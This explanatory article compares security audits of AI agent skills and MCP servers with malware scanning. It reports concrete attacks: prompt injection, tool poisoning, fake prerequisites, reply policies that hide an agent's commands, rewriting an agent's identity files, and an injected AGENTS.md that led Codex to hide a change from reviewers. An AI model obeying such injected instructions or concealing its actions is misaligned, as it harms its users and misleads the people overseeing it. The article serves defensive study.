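# Security audits built for AI agents, compared with malware scanning

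## What do AI agents install, and how does a malware scanner check it?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer. It can open files, run commands, send messages and call online services, often without asking its user at each step. People extend their agents with third-party packages. These usually combine program code with written instructions that the agent follows, so a malicious author can put harmful content in either. A malware scanner is a general tool that checks files against the hashes, signatures and code patterns of known malware. An agent-specific audit, a newer kind of check, also covers the instructions and permissions, and checks whether they fit the package's stated purpose.

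### Skills and MCP servers

Packages come as skills, as MCP servers, and as plugins, which are add-ons for one particular agent program and may bundle the other two.

An agent skill is a folder that equips an agent for one kind of task. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares it to an onboarding guide for a new hire. The format has since become an open standard, and Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, a text file called SKILL.md. The file opens with a short block of fields, called the front matter, which must include the skill's name and a description of up to 1,024 characters that covers what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow, in any format. The folder can also contain scripts, reference documents and templates. An optional, experimental field lists tools the skill may use without further approval, but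 not every agent supports it. No field requires the author to list the files, accounts or network addresses that the skill will access. The standard's validation tool checks the front matter and the naming rules, but it doesn't check whether the skill is safe.

An agent loads a skill in stages. At start-up it copies the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt, the text the model receives before any request. The description therefore reaches the model in every session, even if the user never needs the skill. When a task seems to match a description, the agent loads the rest of SKILL.md, and it opens further files only when the task needs them. Anthropic's example is a skill for PDF documents. Its SKILL.md points to a second file about filling in forms, which the Claude model opens only when there is a form to fill. The folder also holds a Python script that extracts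 the form fields from a document, and Claude can run that script without reading it first. This saves room in the model's context, but it also means that a skill's code can run on a machine before any model has read any of it.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language-model applications to outside data and functions. The application that contains the model, called the host, connects to the server through a client. The server can offer tools (functions for the model to execute), resources (data) and prompts (templates). In the protocol's July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026), servers declare which of these features they support when a client asks. The declaration covers only the kinds of feature on offer, so the agent depends on a text description written by the server's author to know what a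 particular tool does. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Erichsen and colleagues warn that agents may treat such descriptions as instructions.

An MCP server can also run on its publisher's own machines, which leaves the user with no files to scan. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 67% of MCP servers run this way, based on a study by the company Ox Security.

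Everything an agent installs, whether code or instructions, acts with the agent's own permissions. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, can execute shell commands, change files and use the network. Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found no isolation between a skill's logic and the agent's authority, so an installed skill can act through accounts the agent has already logged in to. Browser extensions run in a sandbox, which limits their access to the rest of the machine. OpenClaw has a sandbox too, but it has full system access by default unless the user turns the sandbox on, according to researchers at the company HiddenLayer quoted by The Hacker News. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, research lead at Ox Security, said "the agent already has the permissions it needs," so a malicious package has little need to break into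 anything.

### How a malware scanner works

The hash lookup takes the least computation of the scanner's methods. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string that is, for practical purposes, unique to its exact contents. The scanner computes this string and searches for it in a database of files already judged. A match with a known malicious file is close to conclusive, but the absence of a match means very little because the file may be new. IT之家's *速查：专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷* (2026) describes a campaign of malicious skills for the coding agent Claude Code. In late November 2026, one of them was still on a public skill directory with passes from three separate audits, and nobody had submitted its malicious files to VirusTotal, the largest of the shared databases discussed below.

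A signature is a sequence of bytes typical of a malware family. It allows a looser match, so it can catch a variant that no one has catalogued. Pattern rules allow an even looser match. An analyst writes a condition, often in a rule language called YARA, and the scanner flags every file that meets it. Applying signatures or rules to the file itself is static analysis, which examines a file without running it.

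In dynamic analysis, the scanner runs the file in a sandbox and records its behaviour, and rules can then be applied to the record. Older rules could test which programs had run in the sandbox. VirusTotal's *Process trees in Livehunt* (2026) describes new rules that can test which program started which. This matters because two ordinary Windows programs may be harmless separately but suspicious when one launches the other.

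The last standard method is a reputation check. The scanner assesses a file by its history, or by the history of the web address it contacts, and may not examine the file's contents.

VirusTotal, which Google owns, offers most of these methods through a single upload. According to Koc and colleagues, it collects verdicts from about seventy antivirus engines and from services that rate web addresses, then returns the number of engines that raised an alarm. They describe it as oriented towards signatures and reputation, with executable code as its main target. A tool that VirusTotal (2026) presents for use inside agents has a similar focus. It submits compiled programs automatically but never submits scripts, source code or Markdown files such as SKILL.md, and there are good privacy reasons for not uploading a user's text files. Its strictest setting blocks only files whose exact hash VirusTotal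 has already flagged.

### Recall, precision and false alarms

To measure a scanner, a tester needs ground truth, meaning labels from a source other than the scanner that mark each package as malicious or harmless. Suppose a test set has 1,000 packages, 100 malicious and 900 harmless, and the scanner flags 80 of the malicious ones and 45 of the harmless ones.

| Measure | Definition | Result in the example |
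| - | - | - |
| Recall | Share of malicious packages that the scanner flags | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless packages that the scanner flags | 45 / 900 = 5% |
| Precision | Share of flagged packages that are really malicious | 80 / 125 = 64% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) ≈ 0.71 |

Recall is calculated only from malicious packages and the false-positive rate only from harmless ones, but precision is calculated from both, so it depends on how common malicious packages are. If only 10 of the 1,000 packages were malicious, the same scanner would flag 8 of them and about 50 harmless ones, and its precision would drop to roughly 14%.

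### The malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw users get most of their skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace. According to Antiy's *ClawHavoc*, the security company Koi discovered a coordinated run of malicious skills there on 1 February 2026. Koi (2026) had audited all 2,857 skills then on the site and judged 341 of them malicious, about 12%. It attributed 335 of these to what looked like a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. By 16 February, Koi's count had risen to 824, but the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen below 8%.

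Most of the skills posed as tools people would want, including 111 cryptocurrency tools and 57 YouTube utilities. Another 29 had names close to ClawHub's, to catch users who mistyped it. The documentation looked professional and told users to first install a "prerequisite", which was malware. On Macs, it was Atomic Stealer, a program sold to criminals by subscription that collects passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The six skills outside the main campaign worked differently. One, disguised as a weather tool, sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside address.

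VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2 February 2026) reported similar findings from its own data. VirusTotal had analysed more than 3,016 OpenClaw skills and found hundreds with malicious characteristics, and it judged all 314 skills from one publisher malicious. Its worked example is a skill called "Yahoo Finance". The package contained almost no code and no antivirus engine flagged it, but its instructions eventually led to a Mac program that 16 engines flagged.

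The overall rate is less certain than these counts suggest. The security company Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42, estimated that around 17% of the skills it analysed in the first weeks carried malicious payloads, while Koi's figure was 12%. Each company drew its own sample, made its own judgements, and sells security products. VirusTotal also cautioned that many of the skills it had flagged were merely careless, with exposed passwords or excessive permissions. Including those skills gives a higher count than including only deliberate attacks.

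*Technical Report* (2026), on threats in the skill ecosystem, reports that many skills in the first documented campaign relied on prompt injection as well as conventional malware. Prompt injection is text that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's.

### The OpenClaw and VirusTotal pipeline

The Decoder reported that OpenClaw responded to the attack that same month by announcing a partnership with VirusTotal. From then on, every skill published on ClawHub would go through an automatic scan, and OpenClaw described each step of it.

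ClawHub packs the skill's files into a ZIP archive, always with the same compression and timestamps, so that identical contents produce an identical archive. It adds a small file with the publisher's details and the version history. It then computes the archive's SHA-256 hash and looks it up at VirusTotal. If VirusTotal already has a verdict on the archive from Code Insight, its analysis feature, ClawHub uses that verdict. Otherwise it uploads the archive for a fresh scan. A new release will normally have no match, so the lookup probably does more to avoid repeated scans than to detect malware.

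Code Insight then passes the package's contents to Gemini, Google's language model, starting with SKILL.md and continuing through any scripts and other files the skill refers to. Gemini summarises the skill's behaviour from a security point of view, covering whether it downloads and runs outside code, reads sensitive data, uses the network, or contains instructions that could push the agent into unsafe actions.

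ClawHub acts on the verdict automatically. It approves benign skills, adds a warning to suspicious ones but leaves them available, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans all active skills every day in case one that earlier came out clean has turned malicious. OpenClaw's published approval rule refers only to the Code Insight verdict and doesn't specify what happens when Code Insight finds a skill benign but some of the antivirus engines do not.

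In its announcement, OpenClaw called the scan "not a silver bullet" and told users that a clean scan does not mean a skill is safe. It said a skill that tells an agent in natural language to do something malicious will not trigger a virus signature, and a "carefully crafted prompt injection payload won't show up in a threat database".

Both gaps concern signatures and databases. Code Insight should close part of them, because its model checks for harmful instructions, among other things, but the announcement gives no recall or false-positive rate to show how much. Unit 42 examined ClawHub between February and May 2026, with the new screening in place, and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. OpenClaw deleted them after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 does not say how many skills it examined, so a miss rate can't be calculated. Malicious skills also kept appearing. In November,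 Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reported a new count by the security company Acronis.

The pipeline also makes it harder to separate a malware scanner from an agent-specific audit. VirusTotal is the standard example of a general scanner, yet the component that decides whether ClawHub approves a skill is Code Insight, a language model that reads the skill's instructions. Google Cloud describes Code Insight as part of a move towards "semantic analysis" of the instructions and context that an agent receives. Generic and agent-specific checking therefore differ in degree, and a test result for "VirusTotal" is hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to the antivirus engines, Code Insight, or both.

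VirusTotal wrote that Code Insight's goal was to summarise what a skill actually does, rather than what it claims to do, but ClawHub has since added checks that start from those claims. In June 2026 OpenClaw described a new arrangement in which another language model gives the final verdict, using results from three scanners, including VirusTotal. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* now classes VirusTotal's output as "telemetry" and describes the audit as mainly a check of coherence, meaning whether a package's name, summary, requested authority and actual content match what a user would reasonably expect.

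## What does an agent-specific audit examine that a malware scanner does not?

Signatures work because malware authors reuse code, but a harmful instruction has no fixed text to match. An attacker can word it in many ways, and almost the same sentence may be legitimate in another package. For example, a backup tool has good reason to read a user's files and send them to a server, but a recipe finder does not. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) argue in *MalSkillBench*, a benchmark of malicious agent skills, that malice in a skill usually depends on whether the advertised task justifies the authority and actions the skill requests. Some audits make this comparison formally, but any audit that judges the fit has to read parts of the package that a scanner built for executable files would skip.

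Guo and colleagues sort malicious skills by where the malicious content appears. Code injection puts it in scripts or code blocks, and prompt injection puts it in the written text. In a mixed attack, the text tells the agent to prepare a file that a script then uses to do the damage, so neither part needs to look fully malicious on its own. They also list fifteen kinds of malicious behaviour. Nine are familiar from ordinary malware, such as stealing credentials or encrypting files for ransom, and an attacker can deliver them through code or instructions. The other six act on the agent's reasoning and work only through instructions.

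| Instruction-only attack | Effect on the agent |
| - | - |
| Role hijack | Replaces its identity with another one |
| Safety bypass | Tells it to ignore its safety rules |
| Instruction override | Cancels instructions it already has |
| System prompt leak | Induces it to reveal its system prompt |
| Goal hijacking | Covertly redirects its task |
| Content manipulation | Puts biased or false content into its output |

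### Written instructions

Agents are meant to follow a skill's instructions, and the underlying model has no dependable way to recognise harmful ones. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), which covers a report by the software security non-profit OWASP, explains why. The system prompt, the user's request and any retrieved text all reach the model as a single stream of tokens, and nothing in the stream reliably separates commands from data. OWASP linked prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its list of the main risks for agents.

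An attacker can use instructions alone to make an agent do almost anything its permissions allow. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign that Zenity Labs found on skills.sh, the cloud company Vercel's public directory of skills. The attackers published harmless copies of existing skills and later added instructions for the agent to collect SSH keys (which give access to other machines), cloud and database credentials and other secrets, and send them to the attackers. One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs, though the same user may have installed them more than once.

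Instructions like these can pass for ordinary steps in a task. Guo and colleagues point out that a malicious skill can present access to credentials as setting up authentication, and the collection of files as synchronising context. Harmless skills also set up authentication and synchronise context, so a rule that flagged every mention of an access token would flag many of them along with the malicious ones.

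One example of an instruction override is a ClawHub skill named autonomous-mobile-builder. It places a mandatory reply policy at the top of SKILL.md, above an otherwise benign workflow. The policy restricts the agent to one fixed reply, forbids it to explain what it is doing, and sends all its actions through the channel that executes commands, so a user would learn very little about those actions from the conversation. The skill attacks the order of priority that decides which instruction the agent obeys. No signature separates it cleanly from legitimate skills, because they also set a role, a reply style and an output goal. An auditor has to judge whether building a mobile app gives the agent any reason not to explain its commands.

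Some written instructions contain text that a pattern rule could match. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes a weather skill whose SKILL.md offers a one-line command for trying it out. The command shows the weather, then adds the attacker's key to the list of keys that can be used to log in to the machine. This gives the attacker access only if the machine runs a reachable login service, and VirusTotal considers it a proof of concept. Few weather tools need to change that list, so a simple rule would probably catch this case if the scanner reads Markdown files.

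### Tool descriptions

In tool poisoning, an attacker puts harmful instructions in the description of a tool on an MCP server. Invariant Labs, a security company, first disclosed the attack in April 2025. In its demonstration, a tool appeared to the user to add two numbers, but its full description, which only the model saw, told the agent to read private files on the user's computer and pass their contents to the tool along with the numbers.

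A malware scanner has little to match in a tool's description, which is a few sentences of prose that differ for each tool. If the tool runs on a remote server, the publisher can also change the description later without sending the user anything to install.

Malicious MCP servers can also do harm through ordinary code. According to Help Net Security, the first one that researchers caught in the wild was postmark-mcp, which had fifteen clean releases before its author added a single line that sent data out. A check of the new release's code could have found that line, but a reputation check could easily have missed it because the package had a good history.

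### Requested permissions

An audit looks for permissions that the task doesn't need and for permissions that are dangerous together. A permission does no harm until something uses it, and the request looks the same in an honest package and a malicious one. The researcher Simon Willison uses the name "lethal trifecta" for one dangerous combination, in which an agent can read private data, takes in text that an attacker could have written, and has some way to send data out. If an agent has all three, one injected prompt can be enough to make it find sensitive data and send it to an attacker. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" applies this idea by allowing an agent that works without human approval to have at most two of the three. The three can come from one package or from several combined.

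An audit also needs to examine approvals that the user gives in advance. Help Net Security reports a flaw in Cursor, a coding tool with a built-in agent, that let an attacker use commands on the approved list to deliver malicious code. The attack was easier because Cursor ran those commands without asking. The optional field in SKILL.md for pre-approved tools probably deserves similar caution, since a user who accepts it gives up a chance to stop a harmful step.

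### Prerequisites the agent is told to install

Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, and 607 of them (86%) required the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. This attack, the most common so far, needs no malicious code in the package. The malicious program is on another site, and the skill contains a link and a reason to install it. VirusTotal wrote of the "Yahoo Finance" skill that "the malware is the workflow". The sample is less varied than its size suggests, because two accounts published 569 of the skills.

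If a tool for stock prices links to a malicious program, a malware scanner can catch the program when it checks the download, but the agent may already have run it by then. An audit examines the link beforehand, including who controls the site and whether the tool needs the program at all.

The program that an instruction names may not exist at the time of the audit. Aikido's *agent skills spreading hallucinated npx commands* describes an instruction that told agents to run react-codeshift, an unregistered package whose name a language model had invented. The instruction had spread to 237 code repositories, almost entirely because developers had copied the original project. A researcher at Aikido, a security company, registered the name before an attacker could. After the usual burst of downloads from automated mirrors, the package continued to get between one and four a day. The researcher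 attributes these to agents following the skill, which is plausible, though download counts alone can't prove it. A malware scanner could not have had a signature for a package with no contents, but checking whether each named package exists, and who owns it, would have found the problem.

### Content fetched from elsewhere

Snyk, which sells security tools for software developers, scanned 3,984 skills for its *Technical Report*. It found that 17.7% of the skills on ClawHub fetched untrusted outside content, such as web pages or social media posts. Many of these skills are harmless by design. But if a skill reads a public forum, an attacker can post a message there with instructions for the agent, and the skill will pass the message to the agent without the attacker changing the package.

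Other skills fetch their own instructions. Snyk gives the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, whose skill checked for a newer version of itself every few hours and downloaded it. Snyk was concerned that this let the site's operator change the behaviour of agents belonging to 1.5 million users at any time. A skill like this can pass every check when it is published and later load different instructions, and a malware scanner can't have a signature for instructions that nobody has written yet.

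Outside content can also lead an agent to malware without containing any malicious instruction. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports an experiment with llms.txt files, which websites publish as guides for AI agents. Researchers from Pandex checked 8,565 of these files and found 237 faulty references to software packages, including some to packages that no longer existed or whose names were misspelt. They published harmless test programs under such names, and the first agent ran one four minutes later.

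In one set of tests, agents were asked only to build and run a project using a vendor's documentation. OpenAI's Luna and Sol models ran the planted program at least 90% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 at medium effort ran it 30% of the time. The documentation was out of date but not malicious, so even a perfect prompt injection detector would not have flagged it.

### Start-up hooks

A hook is a command that an agent program runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session. Developers use hooks for routine jobs, and a hook's entry in a settings file looks like any other line.

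The skill project-init, another of the cases that Guo and colleagues found on ClawHub, had a setup script that added a session-start hook to Claude Code's settings. Every new session then fetched and ran code under the attacker's control, even if the user never used project-init again. Ordinary malware often gets the same persistence from the operating system, through scheduled jobs or a start-up folder, which security tools have long checked. Using an agent's settings for this is newer. A pattern rule could detect that a package adds a hook, but not whether the hook is legitimate, and the harmful code is on a server whose contents can change.

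Attackers have also used this route outside skills. According to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*, two waves of self-spreading malware in May and June 2026 exploited the configuration files of coding assistants, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor, which gave the malware opportunities to run persistently. The first wave compromised more than 170 software packages.

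Agents can also have their own schedulers. VirusTotal describes an OpenClaw skill that installs a file of recurring tasks and instructs the agent to process it every four hours. On each run, the agent contacts an outside server for new instructions and uploads data. The skill also directs the agent to recruit other agents and counts how many have joined. Its present content looks like an art project or a social experiment, but VirusTotal objects to the mechanism, which a hostile operator could use equally well.

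### Files that set the agent's identity and goals

Many agents load certain text files into every session. In OpenClaw, SOUL.md describes the agent's personality and AGENTS.md sets rules for its interactions and safety. A package that can write to these files can influence every later decision, even in unrelated tasks.

VirusTotal's example is a skill named devinism, presented as a religion for AI and a harmless demonstration of how ideas spread. Its installer adds reminders to both files, and these may remain after the user deletes the skill's folder. Conventional tools have little to detect because no suspicious process has to keep running and nothing has to contact a server. Someone could use the same method to tell an agent never to ask before running a command.

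Two other ClawHub skills, moltbookagent and publish-dist, go further and rewrite the agent's purpose. Guo and colleagues found that their SKILL.md files redefine the agent as an autonomous being that expands and evolves. A helper script then changes the purpose stated in the agent's prompt to serving the attacker's project. It also adds goals, including collecting other agents' system prompts and spreading the project to those agents.

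Snyk also lists both skills as confirmed malicious, but its *Technical Report* says they involve no malicious action as such. According to Snyk, they insert hidden characters into the agent's messages and try to persuade it to abandon its safety rules. These skills are borderline if malice means theft or damage, but they are among the clearest published cases if it includes taking control of the agent's aims. Malware signatures developed around theft and damage, which is one reason an audit for agents needs a category for attempts to control the agent.

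An identity file can also change without a skill being involved. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how the company's security testers built a malicious code library for a simulated project in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The library wrote a new AGENTS.md file that told Codex to insert a five-minute delay into the program and leave the change out of its summary for reviewers. OpenAI accepted the report but concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised library. That conclusion is fair with regard to access, since the attacker was already running code on the machine, but it does not account for the agent itself altering the program and then misleading reviewers about what it wrote.

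### How common instruction attacks are

Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, drawn from the software package registries npm and PyPI and from collections of MCP servers and agent skills. Infosecurity Magazine reports the results. Among the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, while 16% ran code on installation or import, the usual trigger for malware in ordinary packages. Among flagged agent skills, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, 0% ran code on installation or import, and 44% contained instructions for the agent to send data out.

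These are shares of the flagged components, so they don't show how common such attacks are among all skills or servers. The 0% is not very surprising, and it doesn't mean that skills are free of harmful code. A skill normally takes effect when an agent uses it for a task, so an attacker has little need for an installation trigger. Ox sells security products and has a commercial interest in showing that older checks fall short. Still, the result is a practical reason not to rely on a scanner that checks only at installation.

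Counts of prompt injection in malicious skills differ widely. Snyk's prompt-injection check fired on 91% of its confirmed malicious skills, whereas Guo and colleagues describe prompt injection as nearly absent from their 703, with only 12 (1.7%) assigned to attacks that target the agent's reasoning. Much of the gap probably comes from definitions. Guo and colleagues gave each skill one main label, and skills with fake prerequisites mostly went under malware delivery. Snyk counted every check that fired, so one skill could count in several categories. The line between prompt injection and code injection is hard to draw even within *MalSkillBench*, which uses a fake prerequisite as its example of how prompt injection reached skills but classes the large majority of its wild sample as code injection. An audit doesn't need to settle which label applies, but comparing these percentages requires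 it.

### How Snyk, Cisco and NVIDIA turn this into checks

Snyk's Agent Scan, formerly MCP-scan, applies a set of policies, each for one type of threat. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues explain in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* that it combines deterministic rules, which always give the same result for the same input, with several customised LLM judges, which are language models that read a package and give a verdict. Guo and colleagues list the tool as using only static rules, which doesn't match Snyk's own description. Snyk counts eight policies, but its table has nine entries. The percentages below are the share of skills in each group that each check flagged.

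| Policy | Risk level | ClawHub, all skills | skills.sh, top 100 | Confirmed malicious |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Prompt injection | Critical | 2.6% | 0% | 91% |
| Malicious code | Critical | 5.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Suspicious downloads | Critical | 10.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Improper credential handling | High | 7.1% | 5% | 63% |
| Secrets stored in the skill | High | 0.7% | 0% | 32% |
| Exposure to third-party content | Medium | 17.7% | 9% | 54% |
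| Unverifiable dependencies | Medium | 2.9% | 2% | 21% |
| Direct access to money | Medium | 8.7% | 2% | 10% |
| Changes to system services | Medium | 7.6% | 3% | 39.5% |

The critical policies check for signs of an actual attack. Snyk defines prompt injection, for instance, as hidden or deceptive instructions outside the skill's stated purpose, so the check depends on a judgement about that purpose. The other policies report exposure to risk, which may be unavoidable. For example, a skill that trades cryptocurrency needs access to money.

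In a published audit, Snyk rates skills.sh's *virustotal-automation* (2026), a skill that connects agents to VirusTotal, as medium risk. Snyk warns that the agent will take in results from an outside service, which may include content submitted by strangers. It also warns that the remote MCP server the skill requires can influence the agent while it runs. Snyk doesn't call the skill malicious in either warning, and a malware scanner would have no reason to raise them. A user could reasonably read both and still install the skill.

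The scan of 3,984 skills found at least one critical issue in 534 of them (13.4%). Snyk's staff manually confirmed 76 malicious skills, eight of which were still available on ClawHub when the *Technical Report* came out. Dividing 76 by 534 would not give the scanner's precision, because the staff didn't have time to review everything it had flagged. The 91% and 100% in the last column also call for caution, because Snyk found its confirmed cases by reviewing skills that its own scanner had flagged, so a malicious skill that every check missed was unlikely to be included. Snyk says that the strong results hold only for its curated test set. The zeros for the top 100 skills on skills.sh are better evidence about false alarms, though only for popular and probably well-made skills.

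*AI Agent Skill Security Scanners*, an online reference guide, describes how two open-source tools, Cisco's Skill Scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, each combine several methods. According to the guide, Cisco's tool first checks all the files in a skill against pattern rules, some of them written in YARA. It then uses data-flow analysis, also known as taint tracking, which marks data from a sensitive or untrusted source and follows it through the code to see whether it reaches a dangerous operation. If a script reads a file of passwords and a later line sends the same data to a website, data-flow analysis can connect the two lines even though each might be harmless alone. Cisco applies it to Python files and to chains of shell commands.

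An optional LLM judge analyzes the skill's meaning. Users can run it several times and take the majority verdict, which reduces the effect of a single odd answer. A final component combines the findings from all the methods and filters out those with too little agreement. This should reduce false alarms, but it could also remove a correct finding that only one method could make. That would be most likely with an attack written entirely in prose, which data-flow analysis can't detect.

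SkillSpector first checks 64 patterns in 16 categories, follows data through the code, applies YARA malware signatures and looks up the package's dependencies in a public database of known vulnerabilities. The categories include prompt injection, excessive agency (more freedom to act than the task needs), memory poisoning, system prompt leakage, rogue agent behaviour and risks specific to MCP. The guide lists no dedicated category in Cisco's tool for memory poisoning or MCP. In an optional second stage, a language model uses context to reclassify borderline findings. SkillSpector then gives the skill a severity score from 0 to 100. If the model only reviews what the patterns have already found, a harmful instruction that matched no pattern would get through, so the second stage may do more to reduce false alarms than to catch threats the first stage missed.

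These audits still have much in common with malware scanning. Both tools use YARA, and Cisco's can also look up file hashes at VirusTotal. Static analysis of scripts is much the same whether the script belongs to a skill or to any other program. With the optional language model switched off, either tool is largely a pattern matcher with rules written for agents, and its detection scores need to be read with that setting in mind. In one respect, these tools do less than a full malware scanner. VirusTotal can run a program in a sandbox, but the part of Cisco's data-flow analysis that it calls "behavioural" examines the code's structure without running it, and SkillSpector can't assess run-time behaviour or encrypted or compiled code.

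## How is a package's stated purpose compared with its behaviour?

The checks by Snyk, Cisco and NVIDIA mostly look for individual warning signs. Other methods list what the author claims the package does and what it really does, then treat any difference as something to explain.

### History: phone apps

Researchers first automated this comparison for phone apps. An Android app had to request permission to use the address book, for example, and the user had to decide whether the request made sense. *WHYPER* (Pandita, Xiao and colleagues, 2013) searched each app's market description for a sentence that explained the permission. It analysed the grammar of each sentence, because a keyword search would also match phrases like "contact me", which have nothing to do with reading a user's contacts. On 581 popular apps and three permissions, it found the relevant sentences with 82.8% precision and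 81.5% recall. These figures measure how well it found explanations, not malware. *Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions* (Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues) introduced CHABADA, which compared each app with its peers instead. It took a collection of apps presumed benign, grouped them by the topics of their descriptions, and looked in each group for apps that used unusual system functions (Kuznetsov, Gorla and colleagues, 2014). A weather app that sends messages would be an outlier among weather apps. Gorla and colleagues applied CHABADA to more than 22,500 apps, and it flagged 56% of new malware without using any known malware patterns.

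### Behavioral Integrity Verification

*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) applies the idea to agent skills with a method called BIV. Wu, Li and Liu, who wrote the paper, all work at Palo Alto Networks, and the company's Unit 42 explains the method in plain language in *Trust No Skill*.

BIV divides a skill into metadata, code and written instructions, and translates all three into one fixed vocabulary of capabilities. The declared set, D, contains the capabilities that the metadata and descriptions communicate. The actual set, A, contains those that the code and instructions use. Subtracting one set from the other gives two kinds of deviation:

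- A − D is the set of undeclared capabilities, which the skill uses but its author never disclosed.
- D − A is the set of unused declarations, which the author claimed but never implemented.

The vocabulary has 29 capabilities in seven categories, and each category has a severity level.

| Category | Capabilities | Severity |
| - | - | - |
| Network (4) | Outbound web requests, other outbound connections, inbound connections, downloading and running a file | High |
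| Filesystem (7) | Reading project files, sensitive files or the home folder; writing; writing to sensitive places; listing; deleting | Medium |
| Process execution (4) | Running a program, running a shell command, evaluating text as code, evaluating code built at run time | High |
| Environment (3) | Reading specific, sensitive or all environment variables (settings that often hold secrets) | High |
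| Encoding (3) | Base64, cryptography, compression | Medium |
| Credential (3) | Reading, creating or transmitting credentials | Critical |
| Instruction-level threats (5) | Overriding instructions, concealment, identity hijack, silent execution, instructions to send data out | Critical |

A shared vocabulary lets a reviewer check each deviation separately instead of relying on one overall judgement. However, BIV can't count behaviour outside the 29 capabilities.

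BIV builds the declared set using a parser to read the structured fields and a language model to read the prose descriptions. It builds the actual set using code analysers to read the scripts and a language model to read the instructions. The Python analyser can follow data from one function to another. For JavaScript, TypeScript and shell scripts, BIV only matches text patterns and connects a data source to a destination only if both are in the same file, so it undercounts flows between files in those languages.

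BIV uses three filters to limit fabricated output from the language models. It discards an answer that only repeats the list of categories, rejects any capability without a matching quotation from the skill, and requires relevant keywords near high-risk capabilities. The quotation filter removes 5.7% of the capabilities that the models identify.

Declarations and instructions can be hard to separate because a skill's text often contains both. BIV sorts text by its content rather than by the file it appears in, so a line in the front matter that orders the agent to use the skill for every question counts as behaviour. According to Unit 42, the language model also reads the prose of SKILL.md for claims, so one file can provide evidence of both stated purpose and behaviour.

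BIV also records chains, which trace data from a source, through any transformations, to a destination. A chain might start with an environment variable, encode it, and end in a web request. Four combinations get their own flags, which Wu and colleagues call compound threats:

- An exfiltration chain reads data, may encode it, and sends it out.
- A remote code execution chain downloads a file, writes it to disk and runs it.
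- Code obfuscation decodes hidden text and evaluates it as code.
- A data lineage violation moves data from a file to another file or to the network without disclosing it.

### One credential read in two skills

Suppose a weather skill and a deployment skill contain the same line of code, which reads the access key for the user's cloud account. The weather skill's description is "Gets tomorrow's forecast from an online service". The deployment skill's description is "Puts the newest version of your website live with your saved cloud access key, then deletes the local log file". Both skills make web requests, but the deployment skill has no code to delete the log.

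| | Weather skill | Deployment skill |
| - | - | - |
| Declared (D) | Web request | Web request, credential read, file deletion |
| Actual (A) | Web request, credential read | Web request, credential read |
| Undeclared (A − D) | Credential read | None |
| Unused (D − A) | None | File deletion |

Reading credentials is a deviation for the weather skill but not for the deployment skill. A rule that checked only the line of code would have to flag both skills or neither.

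The subtraction tests whether the author disclosed a capability, but someone still has to judge whether the skill's purpose justifies it. If the author of the weather skill added "reads your cloud access key" to the description, A − D would be empty, although no forecast needs that key. BIV also records the type of destination but not its address, so a deployment skill that sent the key to a criminal could produce the same result as one that sent it to the cloud provider.

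### Deviations across the OpenClaw registry

Wu and colleagues collected 49,943 skills from OpenClaw's registry in early 2026, and BIV reported 250,706 deviations in them. Of these, 135,187 were undeclared capabilities, and the rest, almost half, were unused declarations. Counted by name, 80.0% of skills had at least one deviation that fitted into one of 137 groups of similar cases. The share rises to 91.0% when every skill is counted separately and deviations outside those groups are included.

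Both figures partly reflect the skill format, which doesn't require authors to list a skill's capabilities. The definition of a deviation also matters. Unit 42 writes that a skill passes if it declares all its actual capabilities, but it also counts an unused declaration as a failure. The 80.0% includes both undeclared capabilities and unused declarations.

A second program then sorted 163,754 of the deviations by probable cause. It attributed 81.1% to developer oversight and 18.9% to adversarial intent. Fifteen fixed rules assigned 45.9% of these labels, and Claude Opus 4.6 assigned the rest after looking at all of a skill's deviations together. The oversight figure includes 8,004 deviations that the program could not attribute to either cause. Excluding them from the total would lower it to 80.1%.

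The rules make oversight look more common because they generally label unused declarations as over-engineering or documentation errors. If nearly all the adversarial labels fell on undeclared capabilities, as Wu and colleagues indicate, the adversarial share of undeclared capabilities would be closer to 31% than 19%.

The shares for separate categories also need careful interpretation. The program classified 96% of undeclared instruction-level threats as adversarial, compared with 56% for credentials, 37% for network access, 12% for process execution and 10% for the filesystem. But its first rule labels any instruction-level capability as instruction hijacking, so the 96% largely follows from that rule. Another rule treats credential access combined with outbound traffic as credential theft. The deployment skill in the example above would match this rule if its author forgot to mention the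 key.

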